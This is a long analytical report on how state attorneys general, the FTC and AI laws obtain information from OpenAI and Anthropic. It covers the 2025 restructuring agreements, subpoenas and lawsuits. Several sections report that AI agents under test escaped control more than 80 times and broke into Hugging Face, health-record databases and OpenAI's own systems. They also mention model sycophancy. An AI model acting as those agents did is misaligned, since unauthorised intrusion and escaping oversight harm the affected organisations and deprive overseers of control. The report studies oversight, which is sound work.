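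Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. The directors most concerned about safety lost their seats, and several safety researchers later left. Fried argues that the 2025 restructuring did not solve the problem, because the Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than their predecessors. He expects no drama from the current board, which he says Altman selected, but thinks the structure also has to work under future directors who may be less friendly.

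Fried prefers Anthropic's version because a supermajority of investors could end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed, which should discourage the trustees from going too far. But he said this in June 2026, before Anthropic published its new share structure. If the founders' 50.1% counts in such a vote, outside investors can no longer end the Trust against the founders' wishes, and the check Fried admired is now mostly in management's hands.

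Fried and Reiter base their argument on only three companies, and Anthropic's trustees have not yet faced an open fight. The two failures they describe also differ. The ice cream company's directors announced a decision that everyone could understand and many people hated, while OpenAI's directors had grounds that almost nobody else could see. The OpenAI board's brief public statement gave no examples, and the public learned of Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman only from Sutskever's deposition two years later. Employees sided with a chief executive they knew over directors who would not explain themselves.

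Secrecy may weaken a company's internal overseers as well as the public. Kolter's committee can currently halt a release, and managers have so far complied. If they refused, the committee would need support from employees, investors or the state, and its best evidence would be test results that the company considers confidential.

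## What attorneys general obtained when OpenAI restructured

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, including the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025 they used that position to obtain public reports, regular meetings and advance notice of major changes, but not a general right to inspect OpenAI's records. Because the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board, they could also take the company to court if its managers defied the committee.

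### The power to supervise charities

Delaware's PBC statute gives the attorney general no role, but the much older law of charities gives the attorney general power to supervise them. Brody, in a 2004 article in the *Indiana Law Journal*, quotes a Kentucky court that traced this power to the English king, who supervised charities through his attorney general. According to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the attorney general in most states must still see that charities use their funds properly and that their directors do their duty. Attorneys general commonly use this power when a nonprofit hospital is sold to a for-profit company.

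In Delaware, normally only the attorney general can bring such a case. Howard Hughes founded a medical research institute there in 1953, made himself its trustee, and died in 1976 without naming a successor. The attorney general and the administrator of Hughes's estate sued together in the Delaware Court of Chancery over who should run it. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), Chancellor Marvel dismissed the administrator from the case because the attorney general has "the exclusive power to bring actions to enforce charitable trusts." He reasoned that a charity's beneficiaries are a large and changing group, and that its trustees would face endless lawsuits if any beneficiary could sue.

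The drafters of the PBC statute had a similar fear of lawsuits by beneficiaries, but they left enforcement to large stockholders. Charity law leaves it to a public official, who can act for people who own nothing. The beneficiary of OpenAI's nonprofit is "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), so Delaware's attorney general represents everyone. (The rule against other plaintiffs isn't the same everywhere. A federal court in California let Musk go to trial against OpenAI as a donor.)

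California's attorney general also has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit, although Delaware chartered it. The 2025 agreement between the California Attorney General and OpenAI cites a state law that covers nonprofits formed elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California. Under the internal affairs doctrine, Delaware law governs stockholders' claims, but California can apply its own law to charitable assets in the state.

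Brody found that few attorneys general have the money or the inclination to use their power to enforce charity law aggressively.

### The power to revoke a charter

Under Section 284 of Delaware's corporation law, the state's attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of "any corporation" for abuse, misuse or nonuse of its corporate powers, whether or not a nonprofit is involved. If the court revokes the charter, it can appoint someone to wind up the company. The law covers PBCs, so Anthropic could lose its charter this way.

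Attorneys general have rarely used this power. In 1954 one sued a segregationist group in *Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People*, and the court refused to dismiss the case, quoting an earlier ruling that only the attorney general may seek to forfeit a charter. In 1958 the Delaware Court of Chancery heard a suit to revoke the charter of the Fifth Ward Republican Club. According to Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), states reserve the remedy for severe and continual crimes, such as those of Backpage.com, a website that repeatedly advertised prostitution and child exploitation. The Backpage cases fell partly under a different law, because some of the entities linked to the site were limited liability companies, not corporations. Pileggi (2019), in *Delaware A.G. Obtains Cancellation of LLC Certificate of Formation*, reports a settlement that ended several of these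 companies.

A judge would be very unlikely to dissolve a company worth more than a trillion dollars because its directors had given too little weight to humanity's interests. No court has decided whether neglecting a public benefit counts as misuse of corporate powers. The attorney general could still get documents if a suit under § 284 reached discovery, but the suit would have to seek the company's dissolution.

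### How OpenAI's plan changed

Before the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit managed the for-profit business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new PBC should "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" while the nonprofit worked on causes such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a wealthy minority stockholder with no special say over AI.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan came out. She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had spent a year and a half investigating the first plan and then the revised one.

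In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI (2025) also mentions engagement with both offices in a letter to Bonta that month, along with advice from civic leaders. Musk was also suing OpenAI, and opponents of the plan had published an open letter in April. It is hard to know whose pressure mattered most, but the attorneys general had the legal power to challenge the deal on the charity's behalf, and OpenAI wanted them to agree not to use it.

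They agreed in late October, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. These rows come from a comparison of the old structure, the first plan and the outcome in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025):

| | Before the restructuring | First plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit controls the company | Yes, including its management | No | Through safety approvals and the choice of directors |
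| Attorneys general have oversight | Yes, because the nonprofit was in control | No | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
| Nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The nonprofit's right to more shares, called a warrant, takes effect if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when the public needs caution. OpenAI has not fully disclosed the warrant's terms. The attorneys general have presumably seen them, since both offices considered whether the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit.

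The table also shows that PBC status matters little to an attorney general. The first plan also included a PBC, but the states would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business because the nonprofit would no longer have controlled it.

### What the California agreement gives the state

The 2025 California agreement, a signed memorandum, contains several rights to information. The simplest is in clause 17, which goes beyond the PBC statute by requiring OpenAI Group to publish a report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year. But the clause does not specify what the report must cover, so OpenAI can choose its own measures, as any PBC board can.

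Not For Private Gain publicly asked OpenAI to use its first report to define a safety and security decision, explain when the Safety and Security Committee had delayed models, and describe how the committee learned of the summer's incidents. OpenAI could satisfy clause 17 without doing any of this.

Clause 18 requires senior people from OpenAI Group to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must work with the office beforehand to set an agenda and provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission." These subjects are broad enough to include safety tests, incidents and training, and the officials can ask without evidence of wrongdoing.

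Under clause 19, the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change in who controls OpenAI Group;
- a change to the mission in the company's charter;
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its special share rights;
- moving either organization's headquarters out of California.

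The attorney general cannot veto these changes under the clause, but gets three weeks to examine them and decide whether to go to court.

Under clause 20, the notice must contain all the material facts the attorney general needs for that review, and the office can request further material information and "promptly receive" it. If required information is missing, the notice does not count as filed, so the 21 days do not begin. The attorney general can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense, within reason. This is the strongest right to information in the agreement, because an incomplete notice delays the transaction. But it applies only to the transactions in clause 19, so a decision to release a dangerous model would not trigger it.

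OpenAI must also promptly send Bonta's office the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right, along with any important amendments, and must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The attorney general should therefore know exactly which decisions the committee can block. The public can only guess, because the contract is unpublished.

Under the remaining clauses, a San Francisco court will resolve disputes (clause 24), and neither side can end the agreement alone (clause 27). Bonta agreed not to object provided that OpenAI had left out no material facts (clause 22), and he reserved all his rights (clause 28). If OpenAI misled him, he could argue that his promise no longer binds the state. But the agreement sets no fines and does not specify whether a court could undo the restructuring.

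### Meetings are not inspections

Clause 18 entitles the attorney general to meetings and "timely information," but unlike a stockholder's inspection right, it does not specify any documents. OpenAI initially decides what information to provide and who will present it. If the officials think they have received too little, they can go to court, where a judge would have to decide what "timely information" requires.

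If OpenAI's testers found that a new model gave real help with making a pathogen, clause 18 would not clearly require OpenAI to hand over the test report, or even to mention it before releasing the model. Officials who had heard about the test could ask about it at the next meeting. An evasive answer might lead them to open an investigation, where they could subpoena the report. The meetings are probably most useful for guiding such inquiries, since an official who meets the same executives every quarter should get better at knowing what to ask for.

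The quarterly schedule is a bigger weakness. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face 24 days after its staff linked suspicious activity to their test. That whole period could have fallen between two quarterly meetings. The agreement lets the attorney general ask for more meetings, but he would first need to know there was something to discuss. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI told either attorney general about the problem before it became news.

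California later turned to subpoenas, and in November 2026 it sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes unfair-competition and nuisance law and alleges that OpenAI gave little of substance in response to the subpoenas. The use of subpoenas suggests that the state did not regard clause 18 as enough. It does not prove that the clause failed, because an investigator would probably want subpoenas even if meetings had been going well.

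Only the attorney general and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation are parties to the agreement, so a user, researcher or OpenAI stockholder who thinks the company has broken it can do little except complain to Bonta's office. Even the state might face an argument that the agreement doesn't bind OpenAI Group, which has to write the reports and send people to the meetings but is not named as a separate party. The state would probably answer that the Foundation signed for an enterprise it controls and must make the company comply.

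The agreement does not require either side to publish what OpenAI tells the state. Not For Private Gain found nothing public about how often the two sides meet or what they discuss. Some secrecy is sensible, because executives may talk more freely in private and some test results are dangerous to publish. But it also keeps the public from knowing whether the officials are asking hard questions, or whether the meetings happen at all.

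### Delaware's Statement of No Objection

Jennings's document has nearly the same terms. Not For Private Gain compared it with California's paragraph by paragraph and found equivalents for the annual public reports, the meetings, the 21 days' notice and the experts. The terms on the Safety and Security Committee also match. Delaware's announcement is shorter and mentions only advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance," not the reports or meetings.

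The main difference in substance is that California, unlike Delaware, obtained promises to keep both headquarters in the state and to give notice before moving them. These promises protect jobs and tax revenue, and they help keep the company and its executives within easy reach of Bonta's office. Location matters less to Delaware, because its authority comes from having chartered both organizations.

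The documents also differ in form. California's is an agreement signed by both sides that names a court, while Delaware's is a statement by Attorney General Jennings that she does not object, issued on condition that OpenAI make certain commitments. California might therefore find it easier to sue over a missed meeting or report. Jennings could still use her power over charities if the Foundation's directors neglected their duties, and Not For Private Gain quotes her as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom."

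Having two overseers is useful because one office could keep going if the other lost interest or got a new attorney general who was friendlier to the company. The two offices could also compare what OpenAI had told each of them.

### Could the states get these terms from Anthropic?

Neither attorney general could demand the same terms from Anthropic on the same legal basis, because Anthropic has no nonprofit parent whose directors they could accuse of giving up control or selling assets too cheaply. Charity law would not require either official's consent for the company to issue stock, rewrite its charter or abandon PBC status.

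Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may not give attorneys general a similar role. When Anthropic's lawyers described in 2023 who could enforce the trust agreement, they did not list an attorney general. The Trust's one share also has no economic rights, so there is no charitable wealth for a state to protect. An attorney general might argue that the share's voting power is itself a charitable asset, but that would be a new and difficult case.

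Charitable gifts of Anthropic stock would not give California's attorney general oversight of the company either. Some of the stock that the founders have pledged to give away may go to charities that California supervises, and he could then question how those charities manage it. He would similarly have lost oversight of OpenAI under the first plan, which would have left the nonprofit with a large stake but no control.

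Delaware could threaten to revoke Anthropic's charter under § 284, but the threat would be hard to believe unless Anthropic had broken the law seriously and repeatedly. Both states can also investigate Anthropic under laws that apply to any business. If they found a violation, they could ask for regular reports or meetings as part of a settlement. Those terms would depend on the violation, not on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, so the states could seek the same terms from Google if it broke those laws.

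### A year of compliance

Outsiders struggle to check whether OpenAI is keeping its promises. In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments. It rated five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant," usually because there was no public sign of a breach. It thought three might have been broken and one only partly kept, and it could not judge another. The remaining two, the annual report and the second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board, were not yet due.

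These lawyers know the agreement well and have strong reasons to look for breaches, yet they could confirm compliance with only five terms, a quarter of the total. Most of the five concerned things anyone can see, such as where OpenAI has its headquarters. One exception was the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases, which they could assess only because the committee's chair had testified at Musk's trial.

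The three possible breaches concern safety decisions, the Foundation's resources and the independence of directors. The critics' evidence is suggestive at best. For example, they argue that the Hugging Face attack casts doubt on whether directors put the mission first. It might instead show that staff made bad mistakes without telling the directors. The board papers would help settle which explanation is right, but the critics cannot see them.

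OpenAI met the deadline for the second director. Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October. The report card still concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent." It calls the appointment last-minute, which seems unfair, since by its own count Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. Its broader complaint, about the overlap between the two boards, is stronger.

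The report card also questions how well OpenAI manages conflicts of interest, for which the agreement requires robust policies. About two months after signing, OpenAI made a $20 billion deal with the chip company Cerebras. The critics say that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold stock in the company. Those holdings alone don't prove a breach, because a director with such an interest can step aside from the decision. The critics learned the deal's details from evidence in Musk's lawsuit. The attorneys general could have asked about the deal at a quarterly meeting, but the public did not learn of it through the agreement.

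The critics charge that OpenAI dropped the word "safety" from its mission during the restructuring, but Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since then. The two claims may concern different documents, because OpenAI has described its mission in tax filings and elsewhere as well as in the nonprofit's charter. Clause 3 requires only the charter's mission to stay unchanged, so dropping the word from another document would not breach it. OpenAI does not appear to have answered the report card publicly.

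### Is the nonprofit's control real?

Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, which the consumer group sent before the deal, urged the two officials to reject the revised plan. It argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023 and that the nonprofit's control was only formal. If that is right, the states obtained less than it seems, because even if an attorney general insists that the Foundation's directors use their powers for the public, directors who think like company directors will find reasons not to.

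Not For Private Gain shared much of this worry. It called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It gave most weight to the nonprofit's approval rights over safety decisions. It also said the attorneys general might do more oversight in practice than before, even though the nonprofit now controls less of the business. They could already step in if they chose to, but now they also have specific promises to check and regular meetings for checking them.

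The two groups are partly answering different questions. Public Citizen compared the plan with what charity law should require, and Not For Private Gain compared the result with what OpenAI had first proposed. The evidence is somewhat against Public Citizen's narrower claim that the nonprofit's control is an illusion. The Safety and Security Committee has delayed models, and nobody would need permission from a body with no real power. But there is no public example of the full Foundation board overruling the company on anything important, and because nine directors sit on both boards, there may never be one.

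In its May 2025 letter, OpenAI wrote that its most powerful critics, including Musk, had promoted a false account of the company for commercial gain. That may be a fair complaint about a rival, but it does not address a consumer group's point about who sits on which board. After the restructuring, Taylor praised the new arrangement and acknowledged that OpenAI had changed its plan in discussions with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

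Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI," and Jennings said that she and Bonta had an ongoing duty to hold it accountable, especially on safety. Bonta followed through with a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, but he brought it under laws that would apply equally to a company with no ties to a charity.

Better records would make it easier for the attorneys general to monitor OpenAI. Not For Private Gain urged them not to rely on OpenAI's word, and to require the Safety and Security Committee to write down its reasons for each important decision at the time. The California agreement contains no such requirement. If Bonta suspected that the committee had approved a model because a competitor was about to launch, he could ask its members months later, but there might be no written record of their reasons.

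## What investigations and state lawsuits have compelled

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Officials in Alabama, California and Delaware then subpoenaed OpenAI, as did the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. California also sued. The demands whose legal basis is public rely on laws that apply to businesses of every kind, so an ordinary corporation could have received them too. Little of what OpenAI gave the officials is public. The main exception is its admission to California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

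### Five subpoenas and a letter

An official can usually issue an investigative subpoena without showing that anyone broke the law. The company can negotiate over what to produce or ask a court to narrow the demand, and the official can ask a court to enforce it. OpenAI received every demand in this table, and Anthropic also received one from the FTC.

| Date in 2026 | Official | Legal basis | What the official wanted | Known result |
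|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 42 state attorneys general | Not public, though the subjects suggest consumer law | Records on advertising, user engagement, personal and health data, minors, older people and AI models | Nothing public |
| 3 August (a letter) | 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's | Consumer protection and data privacy laws | Openness about the break-in, preservation of records, protection for whistleblowers and a halt to some tests | Nothing public |
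| 20 August | Alabama's attorney general | Deceptive trade practices law | Records on the break-in, similar incidents, safety measures and staff concerns | Due 14 September; nothing public |
| 30 September, announced 1 October | California's attorney general | State law; the later suit uses unfair-competition and nuisance law | Details of model security and risks | By the state's account, blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted communications |
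| 14 October | FTC | Consumer protection law | Records on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | Nothing public |
| Reported 2 November | Delaware's attorney general | Unclear | Unclear, but the inquiry followed the break-in | Nothing public |

The June subpoena came before the break-in and mostly concerned ChatGPT's users. The coalition investigating OpenAI includes 42 state attorneys general, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of subjects, which includes sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. To learn why a model flatters people, an investigator would need to see which answers OpenAI had rewarded in training, so an inquiry about users can extend to training methods. OpenAI said it took the states'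 concerns seriously and would "engage constructively," according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, organized the August letter. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the 15 states, which include Florida and Texas but neither California nor Delaware. The letter could not force OpenAI to answer, but it put the company on notice to keep its records. The states warned that if they later sued, a court could punish OpenAI for failing to keep them.

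The states also told OpenAI to stop only those tests that prompt models to carry out advanced cyberattacks, until it could show that it had them under control. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that this demand was narrower than most coverage suggested.

### What Alabama asked for

Alabama published its subpoena, so outsiders can see exactly how much a state may demand. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, which cover:

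- all documents relating to the break-in or the tests that led to it;
- the safety measures OpenAI used in those tests;
- the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test, and the documents about those concerns;
- any other incident in which an OpenAI model entered a computer or account without permission;
- OpenAI's oversight of its safety evaluations, including any concerns that it lacked such oversight.

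Alabama asked for far more than a stockholder could inspect. Its request covered the safety team's records, drafts, emails and text messages, whether or not they reached the board.

The state's definition of "OpenAI" includes board members and the OpenAI Foundation but does not name OpenAI Group PBC. Two of the six organizations it lists are the nonprofit under its present and former names. The PBC is covered only by a general reference to parent companies, subsidiaries and affiliates, so its legal form probably mattered little to the lawyers who drafted the demand.

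OpenAI has grounds to resist Alabama's subpoena. The Next Web notes that none of the requests mentions Alabama's consumers, although the state is using a consumer protection law. The subpoena also sets no penalty, so Alabama would have to go to court if OpenAI refused to comply. OpenAI said publicly that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, and would give governments a technical report and publish its findings when it had finished. The report might explain the break-in well, but OpenAI would decide what went into it, whereas Alabama had asked for the underlying documents.

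The request for names could lead investigators to the best witnesses. It would also require OpenAI's lawyers to compile a list of employees who had complained about safety. The 15 states had asked OpenAI in August not to punish anyone for protected whistleblowing, and the concern was reasonable. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures."

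Whistleblower laws may not protect employees who talk to a private evaluator, because such laws often cover only reports to the government. An employee who answers a state's questions under subpoena is in a safer position.

### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC's demands allow the best comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC sent demands to both companies on the same day, even though Anthropic has no nonprofit parent and no agreement like the one OpenAI signed with California.

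*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, first reported the FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC reportedly plans to send demands to other AI organizations later and to make top executives testify. These details come from one unnamed person, but an FTC spokesperson had already confirmed the investigation.

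A consumer protection agency has reason to ask about safety tests and marketing in the same demand, because a company can break consumer law by making a claim that its own records contradict. If a developer advertises that it tests its models carefully, the FTC needs the advertisement to see what the company promised and the test records to see whether it was true. Every public promise about safety therefore gives officials a possible reason to ask for internal information, whether the promise appears in a PBC's benefit report or on an ordinary company's website.

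The FTC has treated public benefit corporations and ordinary companies alike before. In 2024 it sent compulsory orders about AI investments and partnerships to Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, as well as to OpenAI and three ordinary corporations, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft.

OpenAI responded to the 2026 demand by saying that safety was a top priority and that it would engage constructively with the FTC, according to WDOV's *Feds Subpoena AI Firms Over Safety Concerns* (2026). It had given the states a similar response in June.

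### Which power Delaware used

Delaware's subpoena could be the clearest example of officials gaining more access because a company has a nonprofit parent. Attorney General Kathy Jennings supervises the OpenAI Foundation and had reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, but it is not clear which of her powers she used. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported the subpoena on 2 November, a year after that review ended.

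The Delaware Attorney General could use her power over charities to investigate whether the OpenAI Foundation's directors had neglected safety. She relied on that power in October 2024, when she wrote to OpenAI's lawyers after reading that the company might become a for-profit. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) quotes her letter, in which she asked to review any deal before it closed and referred to the beneficiaries' interest in the charity's assets.

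The commitments OpenAI made to Delaware in 2025 might also have given Jennings a reason to investigate. One of them, according to State AG Report, was that the PBC would put public safety and security ahead of stockholders' interests, and the break-in raises doubts about whether the PBC did. But a company's promise does not itself give an attorney general the power to issue subpoenas, so Jennings would have needed other legal authority to demand documents.

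Delaware's attorney general could also have used consumer protection law, as Alabama did, and under that law she could have sent the same subpoena to a company with no connection to a charity. The timing suggests little either way, because several officials with no role in the restructuring were investigating the same incident. Delaware's subpoena is therefore weak evidence that a nonprofit parent helps investigators.

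### What California obtained before it sued

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the break-in in September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco on 16 November, less than seven weeks after serving an investigative subpoena on OpenAI.

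The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's complaint cites two statutes. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets officials act against a public nuisance, something that endangers or obstructs a whole community, such as a polluted river. Bonta seeks civil penalties, an injunction, and an order to end the nuisance.

Neither statute depends on PBC status or on the 2025 California agreement. The introduction to the complaint does not mention the agreement or the balancing requirement, and Bonta's lawyers write that AI developers must act responsibly "like any business." The lawyers might still use a broken promise to the state as evidence of an unfair practice, but they could win without that evidence.

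OpenAI told the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state claims this was deceptive because, according to its complaint, OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models and for weeks ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. To prove this, the state will need to know what OpenAI's staff saw and when. The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI told anyone, because the state argues that the testing itself endangers the public.

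Much of the introduction could have come from public sources, since OpenAI and Hugging Face had both published accounts of the break-in. The lawyers cite OpenAI and unnamed third parties as sources for the later incidents, which include intrusions into foreign health-record databases and OpenAI's own systems. They also quote current and former employees who warn of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control." The state pleads all its facts "on information and belief," meaning it believes them but does not claim to know them firsthand.

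The lawyers say OpenAI "recently admitted" the figure of more than 80 losses of control to Bonta's office, so the figure must have come from the state's own dealings with the company. The introduction does not explain whether OpenAI did so in response to a subpoena, at a meeting under the 2025 agreement or in some other conversation. The difference matters because California could have subpoenaed any company, but only OpenAI had agreed to regular meetings.

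It is hard to tell how much the figure adds to OpenAI's earlier disclosures. Duball reports that by 30 September OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organizations. That number can't be compared directly with the 80 cases, since one loss of control could affect several organizations or none. In its admission, OpenAI also did not say how serious the 80 cases were. An agent that briefly reached the internet and one that attacked a hospital's computers might each count as one case.

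Bonta's lawyers accuse OpenAI of stonewalling. They say it answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. They also say it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, the subpoenas had produced almost none of the internal information the state wanted.

This is one side's account, written to persuade a judge. Large companies often produce documents in batches over several months, and OpenAI may have planned to send more. After Alabama issued its subpoena, OpenAI had also said publicly that its own review was still under way. But a blog post takes little time to review, and a company that wanted to cooperate could have started with the incident logs.

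The lawsuit should give California a stronger way to get those logs, because the state can demand them in discovery if the case survives OpenAI's early objections. The state could also ask whether the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee knew that agents had escaped before they reached Hugging Face.

### Florida sued without inside information

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in early June, more than a month before the break-in became public. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleged that the company marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks, according to the ABA Journal, which describes the suit as the first by any state against OpenAI.

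The Florida Attorney General's complaint relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on judge-made common law. It names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. Florida's lawyers describe OpenAI Group as a public benefit corporation when they identify the parties, as they might describe any defendant's legal form.

Florida claims firsthand knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and pleads everything else on information and belief. California could include a number that OpenAI had disclosed to the state. Florida's case shows that a state can sue based on a company's public statements and seek its internal records later.

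Florida has a separate criminal investigation into OpenAI. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, it began after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A criminal conviction requires more proof than a civil penalty. Prosecutors may also focus on those conversations, which could reveal much about one case but little about how OpenAI tests its models.

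### What the nonprofit parent and the agreement added

OpenAI's nonprofit parent does not seem to have widened the demands for information. Alabama used consumer law to request records from the OpenAI Foundation and its directors. The FTC sent a demand of similar length to Anthropic, which has no nonprofit parent. California's suit names the Foundation, but so does Florida's, so naming it does not show that California Attorney General Bonta needed his power over charities.

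The states with special access to OpenAI, California and Delaware, also used subpoenas later than Alabama did. Alabama issued its subpoena 30 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. In October, California announced a subpoena that it had served 71 days after the disclosure. News of Delaware's subpoena came after 104 days, although Jennings may have served it earlier.

California may have waited because its officials could already ask questions at regular meetings and so saw less need for a subpoena. Shopifreaks (2026), summarizing a Politico report, quotes Bonta as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start." The later complaint makes this explanation less convincing, because California would presumably have known more about the other incidents if the meetings had worked well.

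Three states are too few to support a firm conclusion. Alabama may have moved quickly for political reasons, or because its lawyers could copy parts of the 15-state letter. Nobody outside the California and Delaware offices knows how fast they would have acted without their agreements.

The nonprofit made a clearer difference before 2026. Jennings questioned OpenAI in 2024 because it might be about to move charitable assets, not because she suspected it of harming or deceiving anyone. California asked how the assets would leave the nonprofit, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). An official enforcing consumer law would have struggled to justify either question, since no consumer had lost anything. A nonprofit parent therefore seems to give officials a reason to investigate while a company is still planning a change, whereas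 they have plenty of other reasons after an attack that makes the news.

PBC status seems to have added nothing. None of the officials whose legal basis is public has relied on it.

### What stays secret

Investigators keep most of what they receive confidential. Section 11183 of California's Government Code generally forbids officials to reveal confidential business information obtained by subpoena, except in settings such as court proceedings. Under the FTC Act, documents that the agency obtains through investigative demands are exempt from public records requests. A researcher therefore cannot get OpenAI's test results by requesting them from California officials or the FTC, even after the company has handed them over.

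These rules also protect companies that have done nothing wrong, and may make them more willing to cooperate.

Investigations often become public well before their findings do. OpenAI confirmed the states' June investigation. Alabama released the full text of its subpoena, while an unnamed source disclosed the contents of the FTC's demands. Axios reported on Jennings's October 2024 letter within weeks. She later disclosed her investigation in a brief to the federal court hearing Musk's case, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025).

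A company can also draw attention to an FTC demand by asking the agency to cancel or narrow it, because the request normally becomes public, apart from any parts the agency agrees to keep confidential. A company that wants to avoid publicity therefore has some reason to negotiate privately.

A company can withhold privileged documents, such as confidential legal advice, from investigators. If lawyers direct a company's review of an incident, the company may claim that their report is privileged, but it cannot withhold an existing server log just because it sent a copy to a lawyer. Alabama's instructions require OpenAI to list each document it withholds, with the date, author, recipients and a short description, so the state would at least learn that a report existed and who had received it.

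A lawsuit can make some of the evidence public, as California's did with the 80 losses of control. More may become public if the two sides attach documents to their filings or call witnesses at a trial, though OpenAI can ask the judge to seal trade secrets and security details. Many such lawsuits settle before trial. If this one does, and the settlement does not require OpenAI to publish its records, Bonta's office could know what happened in all 80 incidents without the public learning more than the number.

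## Access under AI laws, securities law and voluntary agreements

AI statutes and securities law require companies to provide some information on a schedule, whereas officials usually send subpoenas after something has gone wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. None of this access depends on PBC status. As of December 2026, California's and the European Union's AI laws are in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

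### What SB 53 makes public

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers companies that have trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to those whose revenue, including their affiliates', was over $500 million in the previous year. It applies from 1 January 2026, according to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

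California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

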